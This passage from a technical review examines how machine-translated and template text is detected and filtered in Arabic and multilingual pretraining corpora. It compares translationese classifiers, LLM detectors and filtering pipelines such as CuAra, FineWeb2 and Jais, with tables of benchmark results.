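| Creator | Anyone | One of two named accounts |
| Articles that fit | 11,126 | 155,275 |

Every "human" article in the data has at least six edits, and every "template" article has at most four, so a program given the edit count can label every article correctly with a cutoff at five. The test is circular because the team used edit counts to create the labels, then used those labels to show that edit counts work. The score of 100% shows that the programs recovered the rule, but it doesn't measure how well the rule identifies translations.

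The rule will misclassify some articles. If an Egyptian historian wrote an excellent article alone in 2022 and saved it twice, its counts would look like those of a template article. If several people later made small corrections to a template article, its counts would look like those of an article written by people.

The test also leaves out the difficult articles. Of the 736,107 articles in the dataset, 569,706 (77%) fit neither set of rules. The team trained and tested its programs on 20,000 articles from the two extremes, so the programs' accuracy on most of the edition is unknown.

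The results from text alone are better evidence. With no information about edits, the programs scored between 88.9% and 99.3%, depending on the method, so the two groups must differ in what they say or how they say it. But the "human" articles are older and probably cover different subjects. They also differ in length, and word count alone gives an accuracy of up to 84.8%. A program could therefore score well by relying on subject and length, for example by labeling long articles about Egypt as "human".

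An independent test would take little work. Egyptian readers could label a few hundred articles chosen at random from the 569,706, and the team could compare the scanner's labels with theirs. Until then, a developer might do just as well by dropping every article that the two accounts created. That rule is easy to check, but it would remove about 95% of the edition, including anything the account holders wrote by hand.

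Neither approach works outside Wikipedia, because ordinary web pages have no public record of who wrote and edited them.

### Copies in other languages

For the wider web, Thompson and colleagues suggest filtering by multi-way parallelism, which means looking up each sentence in a collection like theirs and removing it, or the whole page, if the same sentence exists in many languages. They base this on their finding that translation quality falls as the number of languages rises. They consider the method promising but haven't tested it as a filter for training data.

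The team's program combines existing sentence pairs into larger sets in about a day on one large server. Finding the pairs takes much more computation because it requires comparing billions of sentences across languages. The only public collection big enough for the team's analysis stops in February 2020, so a developer who wanted to filter newer pages would have to build another.

A strict filter based on this method would also wrongly delete good native pages because someone had translated them, along with scripture and other texts that human translators have put into many languages.

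It would also miss translations that have no published counterpart. For example, if the English sentences from Maher Baker's templates never appeared online, the Arabic ones have nothing to match. A page that exists only in English and Arabic would look harmless too, because sentences found in only two languages had the best translations in the study.

### Traces of translation plug-ins

Some machine-translated pages carry signs of how they were made. The WordPress plug-in ConveyThis, for example, gives each language its own web address and adds "hreflang" tags, hidden labels that list a page's language versions for search engines. Another plug-in, offered by the European Commission, can translate a whole website at once and save the result in the site's database.

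Rules based on such signs can be very effective, as the ParaCrawl developers found in small languages. These rules also need little computing power, since a program only has to search for a few strings of code.

Developers have to check a page's code for traces of machine translation before their pipeline extracts the readable text and discards the code. Common Crawl publishes both the original pages and a text-only version, which lacks most of the evidence of translation. Many developers choose the text-only version because it is much smaller. For 2013 to 2024, AlOtaibi and colleagues put it at about 0.75 petabytes, compared with 5.9 for the original pages.

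Some traces are ambiguous. A newspaper with professional translators may also use hreflang tags, so the tags show that a site has several languages but not that software translated it. Ctrl.blog's *How to detect machine-translated webpages* explains that Chrome adds the label "translated-rtl" when it translates a page into a right-to-left language such as Arabic, but this happens in the reader's browser, so the label never reaches a crawler. A translation that someone pastes into a website by hand leaves no trace in the code.

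### Detectors that use only the text

Once the code and the edit history are gone, a detector can use only the text. The developers of HPLT's web corpus used a detector that sorts documents into 25 kinds of web text, including "machine translated". According to *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, it gave that label to 3.3% of the English documents at one setting. The corpus includes the detector's confidence for each label, so users can choose a stricter or looser cutoff. The detector covers only 16 languages.

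#### Translationese classifiers

Other detectors look for translationese. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, trained a classifier for each of five languages on native text and human translations. Most of the text came from European Parliament speeches, in passages of about 2,000 tokens. The classifiers use features such as sentence length, grammatical patterns and the frequency of small words. In German, for example, frequent use of *auch* ("also") suggests native text, and *äußerst* ("extremely") suggests a translation.

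The team then had two language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, translate native texts into each language. The classifiers had not been trained on any machine translations. The last two rows of the table come from a second experiment, which used a cleaner version of the speeches limited to confirmed native speakers.

| Language | Accuracy on human text | Gemini translations flagged | Llama translations flagged |
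|---|---|---|---|
| German | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Spanish | 99.8% | 99.6% | 95.3% |
| Greek | 99.95% | 100% | 92.2% |
| Pashto | 87.5% | 83.0% | 78.0% |
| German, cleaner data | 96.7% | 76.0% | 60.6% |
| Spanish, cleaner data | 88.5% | 89.7% | 87.8% |

The German results fell sharply on the cleaner data, so the problem may not be solved, despite the results in the first three rows. The first classifier may have relied partly on quirks of the original collection. The cleaner dataset was also less than half the size, which could explain some of the drop.

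Accuracy on human text was lowest for Pashto, which is probably the best guide to how detection would work for a language with little text online. The Pashto passages were only ten sentences long, and the native examples came from the Pashto Wikipedia. Valentini and colleagues acknowledge that some of those articles may be translations, in which case the classifier learned from wrong labels.

These classifiers also flag text that nobody translated. When Gemini and Llama wrote directly in German, the first German classifier labelled 60.2% of Gemini's passages and 37.6% of Llama's as translations. As AI-written text spreads across the web, such a filter would increasingly remove it along with the translations. Some developers might welcome that, but they couldn't use the results to measure how much of a corpus is translated.

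Even a fairly accurate classifier can remove a lot of native text. Suppose a corpus has a million German documents, of which 100,000 are Gemini translations. Based on the results from the cleaner data, the classifier would catch about 76,000 of the translations. If it wrongly flags 3.3% of the native documents, it would also discard about 30,000 of those, and more than a quarter of the removed documents would be native.

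Some translations read much more like native text than others, so a yes-or-no label may be the wrong output for a detector. *Translationese-index* (2025) proposes a graded measure instead.

#### Tests on recent translations

Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, gave detectors the harder task of telling machine translations from human ones. Both kinds of translation contain translationese, so the results may understate how well the same detectors would separate machine translations from native text.

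Three large language models from 2025 first labeled single passages without being given any examples. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of human translations that the model wrongly flagged as machine translations, and the second is the share of machine translations that it correctly flagged.

| Text | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, EU law | 26% / 23% | 32% / 16% | 26% / 20% |
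| English, medical | 10% / 16% | 14% / 17% | 12% / 15% |
| Spanish, EU law | 12% / 60% | 16% / 58% | 14% / 57% |
| Swahili, conversation | 17% / 37% | 23% / 46% | 20% / 38% |

Yemanberhan and colleagues conclude that the models recognise human text reliably but miss most machine translations. The models did worse on English legal text, where all three flagged human translations more often than machine ones. They seem to have labelled most passages human whatever their origin. Giving them six labelled examples didn't help consistently, and in Spanish it reduced the share of machine translations they detected.

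Two smaller models trained for the task, mDeBERTa and XLM-R, did better. The team trained both on 110,000 sentences, half translated by people and half by four freely available programs. The scores below are balanced accuracy, which gives human and machine translations equal weight, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Text | mDeBERTa, one sentence | mDeBERTa, up to 300 tokens | XLM-R, one sentence | XLM-R, up to 300 tokens |
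|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, EU law | 66% | 80% | 71% | 66% |
| English, medical | 52% | 74% | 51% | 86% |
| English, conversation | 58% | 76% | 54% | 80% |
| Spanish, EU law | 65% | 69% | 64% | 77% |
| Spanish, medical | 67% | 78% | 66% | 80% |

Longer passages made detection more accurate in nine of the ten comparisons, presumably because a single sentence contains too few clues. This suggests that short template articles are harder to detect. Even without the shortest ones, articles in the Egyptian Wikipedia average about 100 words, far fewer than the passages Valentini and colleagues used.

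The trained detectors also did worse on translations by software that wasn't in their training data. On longer passages of English legal text, mDeBERTa caught 94% of translations by the four programs it was trained on but 85% of those by GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. New translation models appear every few months, so a detector trained this year will soon need to recognize translations by models that weren't in its training data.

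Better translations were harder for some detectors to catch. The team divided the translations into three groups by quality. GPT-5, when given examples, caught 46% of the worst group and 16% of the best. With longer passages, mDeBERTa fell from 88% on the worst group to 55% on the best, while XLM-R stayed at around 80% on all three. Some clues therefore seem to survive in good translations, at least in those by models from 2024 and 2025.

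Neither team tested Arabic. Arabic detectors would need their own training data, ideally with separate examples for MSA and the dialects, and the native examples couldn't come from a Wikipedia edition full of translations. Even a perfect detector would flag both a clear translated lesson on percentages and the article that calls Walter Pell a jug, so a developer who wanted to keep the lesson would need a separate quality test.

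## What filtering does for Arabic and multilingual models

Filtering Arabic web text makes models slightly better. In the most detailed Arabic experiment, applying all the filters raised average accuracy by about one percentage point, but most of the individual steps had effects small enough to be due to chance. The filters remove spam, menus, duplicates and uninformative pages together, so the results don't show how much of the gain, if any, comes from removing translations.

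### One filter at a time

AlOtaibi and colleagues took Arabic text from six points in their pipeline and trained a 1.23-billion-parameter model on about 25 billion tokens of each version. Eight of the ten Arabic tests derive from English ones. The other two, Arabic Exams and ArabicMMLU, consist of exam questions written in Arabic. ArabicMMLU is distinct from the translated Arabic MMLU. The last column of the table gives the unweighted mean of the eight tests derived from English, and all scores are percentages.

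| Training text | Reported average | ArabicMMLU (native) | Arabic Exams (native) | Eight tests from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 33.61 | 32.24 | 31.56 | 41.7 |
| Partly filtered | 34.00 | 32.98 | 28.57 | 42.5 |
| Fully filtered | 33.65 | 32.37 | 29.34 | 42.7 |
| Deduplicated | 34.03 | 33.04 | 28.11 | 42.7 |
| Deduplicated, then fastText classifier | 34.29 | 33.02 | 30.69 | 42.9 |
| Deduplicated, then educational classifier | 34.70 | 33.54 | 30.81 | 42.9 |

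The team trained only one model per row. In a later comparison, it trained three models on different samples of each corpus, and their averages had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, so two single runs on equally good text would typically differ by about 0.4 points. Raw and deduplicated text differed by the same amount, so the rules and deduplication together may not have improved results on this measure. The educational classifier added another 0.67 points, which is some evidence of a real improvement, and the total gain of 1.09 points over raw text is probably real.

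The reported average matches a weighted mean of the ten scores in which ArabicMMLU counts 40 times, Arabic Exams five times and every other test once. The plain mean would be about 40%. This weighting reproduces all twelve averages in the filtering experiments to within 0.01, and probably arose because the testing software counted each school subject as a separate test. About 85% of the weight therefore falls on questions written in Arabic, so the average is a better measure of Arabic knowledge than you would expect from the list of tests.

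The weighting also explains why the average fell when AlOtaibi and colleagues applied the remaining rules, a question they leave for future work. The ArabicMMLU score dropped by 0.6 points at that step, while the mean of the eight tests from English rose slightly. With equal weights, the overall mean would have risen from 40.2 to 40.3.

Scores on the two native exams changed differently with filtering. ArabicMMLU rose by 1.3 points between raw text and the educational selection, while Arabic Exams was highest on raw text, fell by almost 3.5 points by the deduplicated stage, and then partly recovered. Arabic Exams has roughly 500 questions, so the fall amounts to fewer than 20 answers. The raw score also comes from one run, so a repeat is needed to show whether the filters removed something useful for these exams.

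The choice of program for extracting text from web pages mattered about as much as the educational classifier. After the same rules and deduplication, text extracted with Trafilatura gave an average of 34.03%, compared with 33.60% for Resiliparse, a faster program, and 33.39% for Common Crawl's own text-only files. Trafilatura is designed to keep only the main content, and it kept an average of 427 words per page, compared with 1,058 for Resiliparse. The "raw" text in the table had already gone through Trafilatura, which removed much of the junk before the first filter. This may be why the filters seem to add so little.

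#### A classifier that knew only Wikipedia

The fastText classifier trained with Wikipedia as its only example of good text did badly because it rejected almost every page. On the balanced set of 52 pages, its scores imply that it recognised 2 of the 26 that human readers had judged good. The version that also had FineWeb2 as an example of good text recognised 25. On 50 pages from the text-only files, the Wikipedia classifier reached 94% accuracy without finding any good pages, because nearly all the pages were bad.

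The classifier's examples of bad text were web pages that had already passed the rules and deduplication, so it probably learned to distinguish encyclopaedia text from other web text. The team didn't use it to select training data. Doing so would have discarded almost all good web pages and kept whatever resembled Wikipedia, including its templates.

### Four finished Arabic corpora

The text that passed the educational classifier became CuAra, a corpus of 136.9 billion words. AlOtaibi and colleagues compared it with three other public corpora. They again trained every model on about 25 billion tokens, so CuAra's much greater size gave it no advantage. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations over three runs.

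| Corpus | Words (billions) | Reported average | ArabicMMLU | Arabic Exams | Eight tests from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuAra | 136.9 | 34.65 ± 0.35 | 33.57 ± 0.34 | 29.84 ± 0.72 | 43.0 |
| ArabicWeb24 | 17.7 | 33.96 ± 0.28 | 32.81 ± 0.32 | 28.20 ± 1.23 | 43.3 |
| FineWeb2 (Arabic) | 30.3 | 33.52 ± 0.11 | 32.27 ± 0.17 | 28.63 ± 0.04 | 42.8 |
| 101 Billion Arabic Words | 22.6 | 31.54 ± 0.33 | 30.40 ± 0.44 | 28.11 ± 0.52 | 39.4 |

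CuAra's lead over FineWeb2 is much larger than the variation between runs. Its lead over ArabicWeb24 is less certain, since a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in twenty. The lead over ArabicWeb24 also depends on the weight given to the exam questions. If all ten tests counted equally, CuAra would score 40.76% and ArabicWeb24 40.75%. CuAra therefore seems better for exam knowledge but no better for the everyday reasoning and reading that most of the other tests measure.

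Models trained on 101 Billion Arabic Words scored lowest, averaging two points less than the model trained on raw web text, even though the corpus's developers had cleaned it. That gap is larger than the total gain from AlOtaibi and colleagues' filters. A corpus labelled "cleaned" or "curated" is therefore not necessarily better than unfiltered text from a good extraction program.

### Selecting documents in many languages

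Penedo and colleagues tested each step of the FineWeb2 pipeline in nine languages, including Arabic. They trained pairs of 1.46-billion-parameter models that differed only in whether the training text had gone through the step being tested. The filtering rules improved scores in all nine languages. Deduplication helped much more in some languages than in others, and the amount of text available in a language didn't explain the difference.

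Arabic models did best when trained only on pages that the language detector identified as Arabic with a confidence score above 0.8. For Swahili, the best threshold was about 0.3. A high threshold removes pages in the wrong language, but it may also remove Arabic text that mixes dialect, Modern Standard Arabic and French. Tests in formal Arabic would hardly show that loss.

FineWeb2 produced better models than earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of the 14 languages compared. Corpora that specialists had built for a single language sometimes did better than FineWeb2. AlOtaibi and colleagues also found that the Arabic-only ArabicWeb24 did slightly better than FineWeb2.

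#### Keeping the highest-scoring pages

In *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained a classifier for each language on examples of structured, informative text, such as exam questions and answers to users' requests, and kept only the FineWeb2 documents it scored highest. They then trained 1-billion-parameter models on 119 billion tokens per language.

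For Chinese, German and French, the team kept the best 10% of documents, and models trained on them matched the unfiltered baseline after about a sixth of the training. Arabic had too little text for such strict selection, so the team kept 56% of documents, which held about 78 billion of the 127 billion tokens. The gains were smaller. Filtering with the best classifier raised the mean score on 16 Arabic tests from 42.8% to 43.5%.

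That small average hides large changes in both directions:

| Arabic test | FineWeb2 | Selected by the best classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about passages (MLQA) | 19.0 | 23.9 |
| Answering questions about passages (ARCD) | 33.5 | 36.4 |
| School science (ARC) | 41.2 | 43.3 |
| Arabic Exams | 35.8 | 35.4 |
| Everyday reasoning (X-CSQA) | 29.0 | 27.4 |
| Inference between sentences (XNLI) | 70.1 | 65.7 |

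The classifier favours text that resembles questions and answers, and the model improved most at answering questions. It improved on ARCD, which was written in Arabic, so the benefit isn't limited to translated tests. But its score on Arabic Exams didn't improve, as in AlOtaibi and colleagues' experiment. Messmer and colleagues trained each model only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

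This filter was not designed to avoid translations. Its examples of good Arabic included professionally translated MMLU questions, so the classifier learned to rate at least some translated text highly. Other examples came from the Aya Collection, a huge set of instructions and answers in 101 languages that software generated from templates. The team removed 37.1% of the collection's Arabic samples because they contained a marker for unreadable characters, but the filter trained on the remaining text was still useful.

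The team's released corpus keeps the top 10% of documents in all 20 languages, including Arabic, although the team kept 56% of Arabic documents in its experiments. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) later found that Arabic models trained on the top 10% or 20% did consistently worse than models trained on 56%.

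Repetition, rather than strict filtering, may explain this result. To reach 103 billion training tokens, Turki and colleagues had to repeat the top 10% of the Arabic text ten times and the top 20% five times, and training on the same text for more than about four passes is itself harmful. Either way, Arabic has too little web text for developers to use the selection rates that work in English or Chinese.

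Turki and colleagues also filtered French text with a classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic. The resulting model had a higher mean score than one whose filter was trained on French examples. A classifier that has never seen good French is unlikely to detect whether a sentence sounds natural to a French reader. It probably responds to subject, structure and formatting instead, a possibility Turki and colleagues acknowledge. A good translation preserves all three, which is another reason to expect such filters to keep it.

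### Uneven quality in two languages

Most Arabic models also learn English, usually from much higher-quality text. In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025) studied how such a difference in quality affects models trained on English and French. They began with ordinary web text in both languages. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on half English and half French scored 53.5% on general English tests, compared with 56.3% for a model trained only on English.

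To find out whether the loss came from the second language itself or from the quality of its text, the team translated both ordinary and educational English pages into French, so that each language had good and poor text with the same content. When both halves of the training data were educational, the bilingual model came within one point of the English-only model. When one half was educational and the other ordinary, it lost about two points. Poor text in one language therefore seems to reduce performance in the other, while adding a second language has little effect by itself.

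The same study includes a comparison missing from the experiments on translated lessons, between educational pages originally written in Chinese and educational English pages translated into Chinese, both selected in the same way. Models trained on the native pages did better on Chinese exam questions. Models trained on a half-Chinese, half-English mixture of good text scored about a point lower but still beat those trained on the translations. The native pages probably led to better scores partly because they cover what Chinese schools teach, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of translation itself. It does show that a developer who can find enough native educational text should prefer it for this purpose.

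Improving only the English data helps less. *Training Bilingual LMs with Data Constraints in the Targeted Language* (Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2024) trained models on just 250 million tokens of German, repeated to make up 5% of the training, with English for the rest. Keeping only the best 10% of the English pages raised English scores by 3 points and German scores by less than 1 point, which was within the margin of error. Choosing English pages on the same subjects as the tests raised German scores by about 2 points.

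The team then replaced the ordinary English text with educational pages and tried eight target languages. Scores rose only in the Indo-European languages, such as German and Spanish, and not in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. The experiment didn't include Arabic, which isn't Indo-European either, so developers of Arabic models can't assume that cleaner English text will improve a model's Arabic much.

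Filtering the training text in every language improves a multilingual model's results. Messmer and colleagues trained one model on Chinese, German, French, Arabic and Danish, with 119 billion tokens of each. Its French scores were slightly worse than those of a French-only model with unfiltered text, but slightly better with filtered text. The team reports the same change for every language except Chinese.

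### What Arabic developers removed in 2026

Developers of recent Arabic models disagree about how much data to filter out. *AQL-Lite* (2026) started with 885 billion tokens of Arabic web text and kept 215 billion. Simple rules removed almost two thirds of the text. A classifier then removed another 50 billion tokens by discarding every document it didn't classify as Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). This policy excludes native writing in Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic but keeps pages machine-translated from English into correct MSA.

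*Jais 2* (2026) relaxed several filtering rules to keep more clean Arabic. It also added poetry, literature and about 600 million tokens of text in 17 dialect varieties. Experts reviewed the religious texts by hand. The dialect text makes up only about 0.1% of the 624 billion Arabic tokens.

*Fanar 2.0* describes a corpus with 410 billion Arabic tokens, some of them deliberately machine-translated. Its developers measured perplexity with a small model trained on Arabic Wikipedia and removed text that scored very high or very low, including text that was "overly simple". The lower limit could remove some template articles, which score well on ordinary perplexity filters. An educational classifier then removed about 20% of the remaining text.

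*Jais 3* gives the most detail about filtering errors. The team ran its default rules on each source and read samples of the rejected documents. Most of the rejected text was valid, and the team adjusted the settings.

| Source | Removed by default rules | Removed after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Literature, including classical texts | 21.3% | 4.3% |
| Text with vowel marks | 33.8% | 0.27% |
| Conversations in dialect | 12% | 0.8% |
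| Arabic in Latin letters | 100% | 4.6% |
| Reasoning text translated from English | 15.9% | 1.0% |

Some of the causes were simple bugs. A list of offensive words matched strings inside harmless words, including the word for "customer", and correcting it restored 76.4% of the dialect documents it had removed. A rule that checks for common words failed on text with vowel marks and rejected 56% of a collection of hadith, the reported sayings of the Prophet Muhammad. Another rule rejected whole Arabic paragraphs because they contained acronyms such as OPEC.

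The adjusted rules removed 24.6% of documents from the team's Arabic web crawl but only 1.0% of the translated reasoning text. Translations that a developer commissions have no menus or advertisements, so rules against web clutter remove little from them. The low removal rate therefore doesn't show whether the Arabic is correct or natural. The team's human check of these translations covered only 50 short samples, which scored an average of 4.95 out of 5.

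It can be hard to decide what counts as junk in the Arabic Wikipedia. The default rules would have removed 38% of its articles, although only about 0.2% of the removed text was worthless. Deduplication would have removed 63,485 more because it linked short articles with similar wording into long chains, including one of 12,706 articles about Moroccan villages. When the team checked individual pairs, it found only six real duplicates, so it removed those and kept the village articles.

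Thousands of near-identical village articles count as shallow text under the definition used for the Egyptian Wikipedia, but they also contain facts about Morocco that may appear nowhere else in Arabic. Alshahrani and colleagues found no clear effect from removing such text in their experiment with bot-written articles. The *Jais 3* team decided whether to keep the articles by reading them, so its decision is a reasonable judgment but not evidence of how the articles affect a model.

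### Removing translations from instruction data

Bari and colleagues are unusual in saying that they removed bad translations, though they did so from ALLaM's fine-tuning data, not its pretraining corpus. The fine-tuning data consists of questions and answers that teach the pretrained model to respond to users. Its first version had 12 million examples, half in Arabic and half in English. For the second version, the team halved the number of examples, removing low-quality machine-translated Arabic, near-copies and examples of unsuitable length. They also made the questions more varied.

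The team then fine-tuned one 13-billion-parameter model on each version:

| Test | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| ArabicMMLU (native) | 68.0 | 68.5 |
| Arabic MMLU (translated) | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| Arabic Exams (native) | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| Saudi national exams (native) | 66.8 | 65.9 |
| Arab culture and values (ACVA) | 79.8 | 76.7 |
| English MMLU | 63.8 | 63.3 |

Bari and colleagues conclude that filtering is valuable because half the data gave equally good results. This supports filtering as a way to train on less data. The scores don't show that bad translations had been harming the model, since removing them brought no clear improvement. The score on the culture test, where one might expect filtering to help most, fell by 3.1 points. Losing half of the examples could explain the drop, but so could the many other changes between the versions, such as the fall in average question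 length from 147 words to 61.

The same team was less strict about its pretraining data. It kept translated text as half of its Arabic corpus, and it chose not to remove near-duplicates from its natural web text because that would have discarded too much of the scarce Arabic text.

### Why the gains can't be credited to removing translations

None of the pretraining results for Arabic show whether removing machine translations helped, because the filters also removed other kinds of pages. Suppose a filter removes 40 of every 100 Arabic pages: 20 lists of hotel offers, 15 copies of news stories and 5 bad translations. If the model then improves by one point, the score doesn't show which of these removals helped. Neither AlOtaibi and colleagues' pipeline nor the one for *Jais 3* tests for machine translation, and AlOtaibi and colleagues didn't count how many translated pages each step removed.

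Filtering could even have raised the share of translated text while improving the model. An educational classifier discards advertisements and gossip, most of which people probably wrote in Arabic, and keeps clear lessons whatever their origin. The share would therefore rise if many of those lessons were machine-translated.

Doshi and colleagues' experiments in Hindi and Gujarati give more direct evidence about translated text, because they filtered only translations. The gains from filtering support removing poor translations, but don't show that a developer should remove good ones.

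Researchers could run the test in Arabic because CuAra comes from Common Crawl's original pages, whose code sometimes contains traces of translation plug-ins. They could mark the pages with these traces, then train one model on CuAra without the marked pages and another on CuAra with the same number of tokens removed at random from unmarked pages on similar subjects. If the first model did better, the marked translations were doing harm. Three runs of each model would be enough to detect a difference of about one point.

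### Whether educational filters remove local culture

An educational filter could make a model worse at answering questions about everyday life in the places where its language is spoken. AlOtaibi and colleagues trained their classifier on grades that a language model assigned using an English prompt designed for English web pages. Their filter would keep a lesson on photosynthesis but probably remove a forum argument in Egyptian dialect about how to cook koshari.

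When the team translated the prompt into Arabic, the same model gave lower grades to the same kind of pages. The team chose the English prompt because the model followed it better, but the difference shows that a page's grade for "educational value" depends partly on the prompt's language.

Existing tests don't show a loss of local knowledge, but they measure only the kind that appears in exams. The ArabicMMLU score rose from 33.04% to 33.54% with the educational classifier. AlOtaibi and colleagues call this test "Culture-Arabic-MMLU", though only to distinguish it from the translated test. Text selected for its educational value ought to help with school questions, so the gain is weak evidence about knowledge of food, manners or humour.

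The most direct evidence comes from French. Seto and colleagues (2025) tested bilingual models on questions about regional knowledge. They had selected the top 10% of French pages with a classifier trained on English examples, including popular Reddit explanations and answers to instructions.

| French training text | Regional knowledge | French multiple-choice tests (FB-MC) | General tests translated from English |
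|---|---|---|---|
| Translated educational pages | 29.55 | 54.48 | 54.15 |
| FineWeb2 | 31.50 | 60.24 | 53.65 |
| FineWeb2, top 10% | 32.82 | 61.67 | 55.47 |
| RedPajama2 | 31.99 | 60.24 | 52.16 |
| RedPajama2, top 10% | 32.91 | 59.81 | 53.37 |

Selection raised the regional scores for both native corpora, by 1.3 and 0.9 points. The model trained on translated lessons had the lowest regional score, even though it beat unfiltered FineWeb2 on the translated tests. In French, strict selection from native pages therefore did not reduce the model's regional knowledge, but using translated pages apparently did. These differences are small. French also has far more web text than Arabic, so its best 10% can still cover a lot about local life.

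Turki and colleagues' multilingual filter also raised scores in Spanish and Chinese. On INCLUDE, which collects exam questions with regional content, the Spanish score rose from 34.9% to 38.9% and the Chinese score from 34.7% to 35.4%. But INCLUDE questions were also among the classifier's examples of good text, so the filter favored pages that resemble the test. A filter trained without those examples might not help as much.

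None of these experiments tests dialect, proverbs or everyday customs in Arabic. Penedo and colleagues say they didn't consider cultural alignment when choosing their tests. AlOtaibi and colleagues could fill part of this gap without training new models, by giving CAMeL's fill-in-the-blank prompts to the ones they trained on deduplicated and educational text. So far, the clearest evidence that filters remove local Arabic writing is the dialect and Latin-letter text that the default rules rejected for *Jais 3*.
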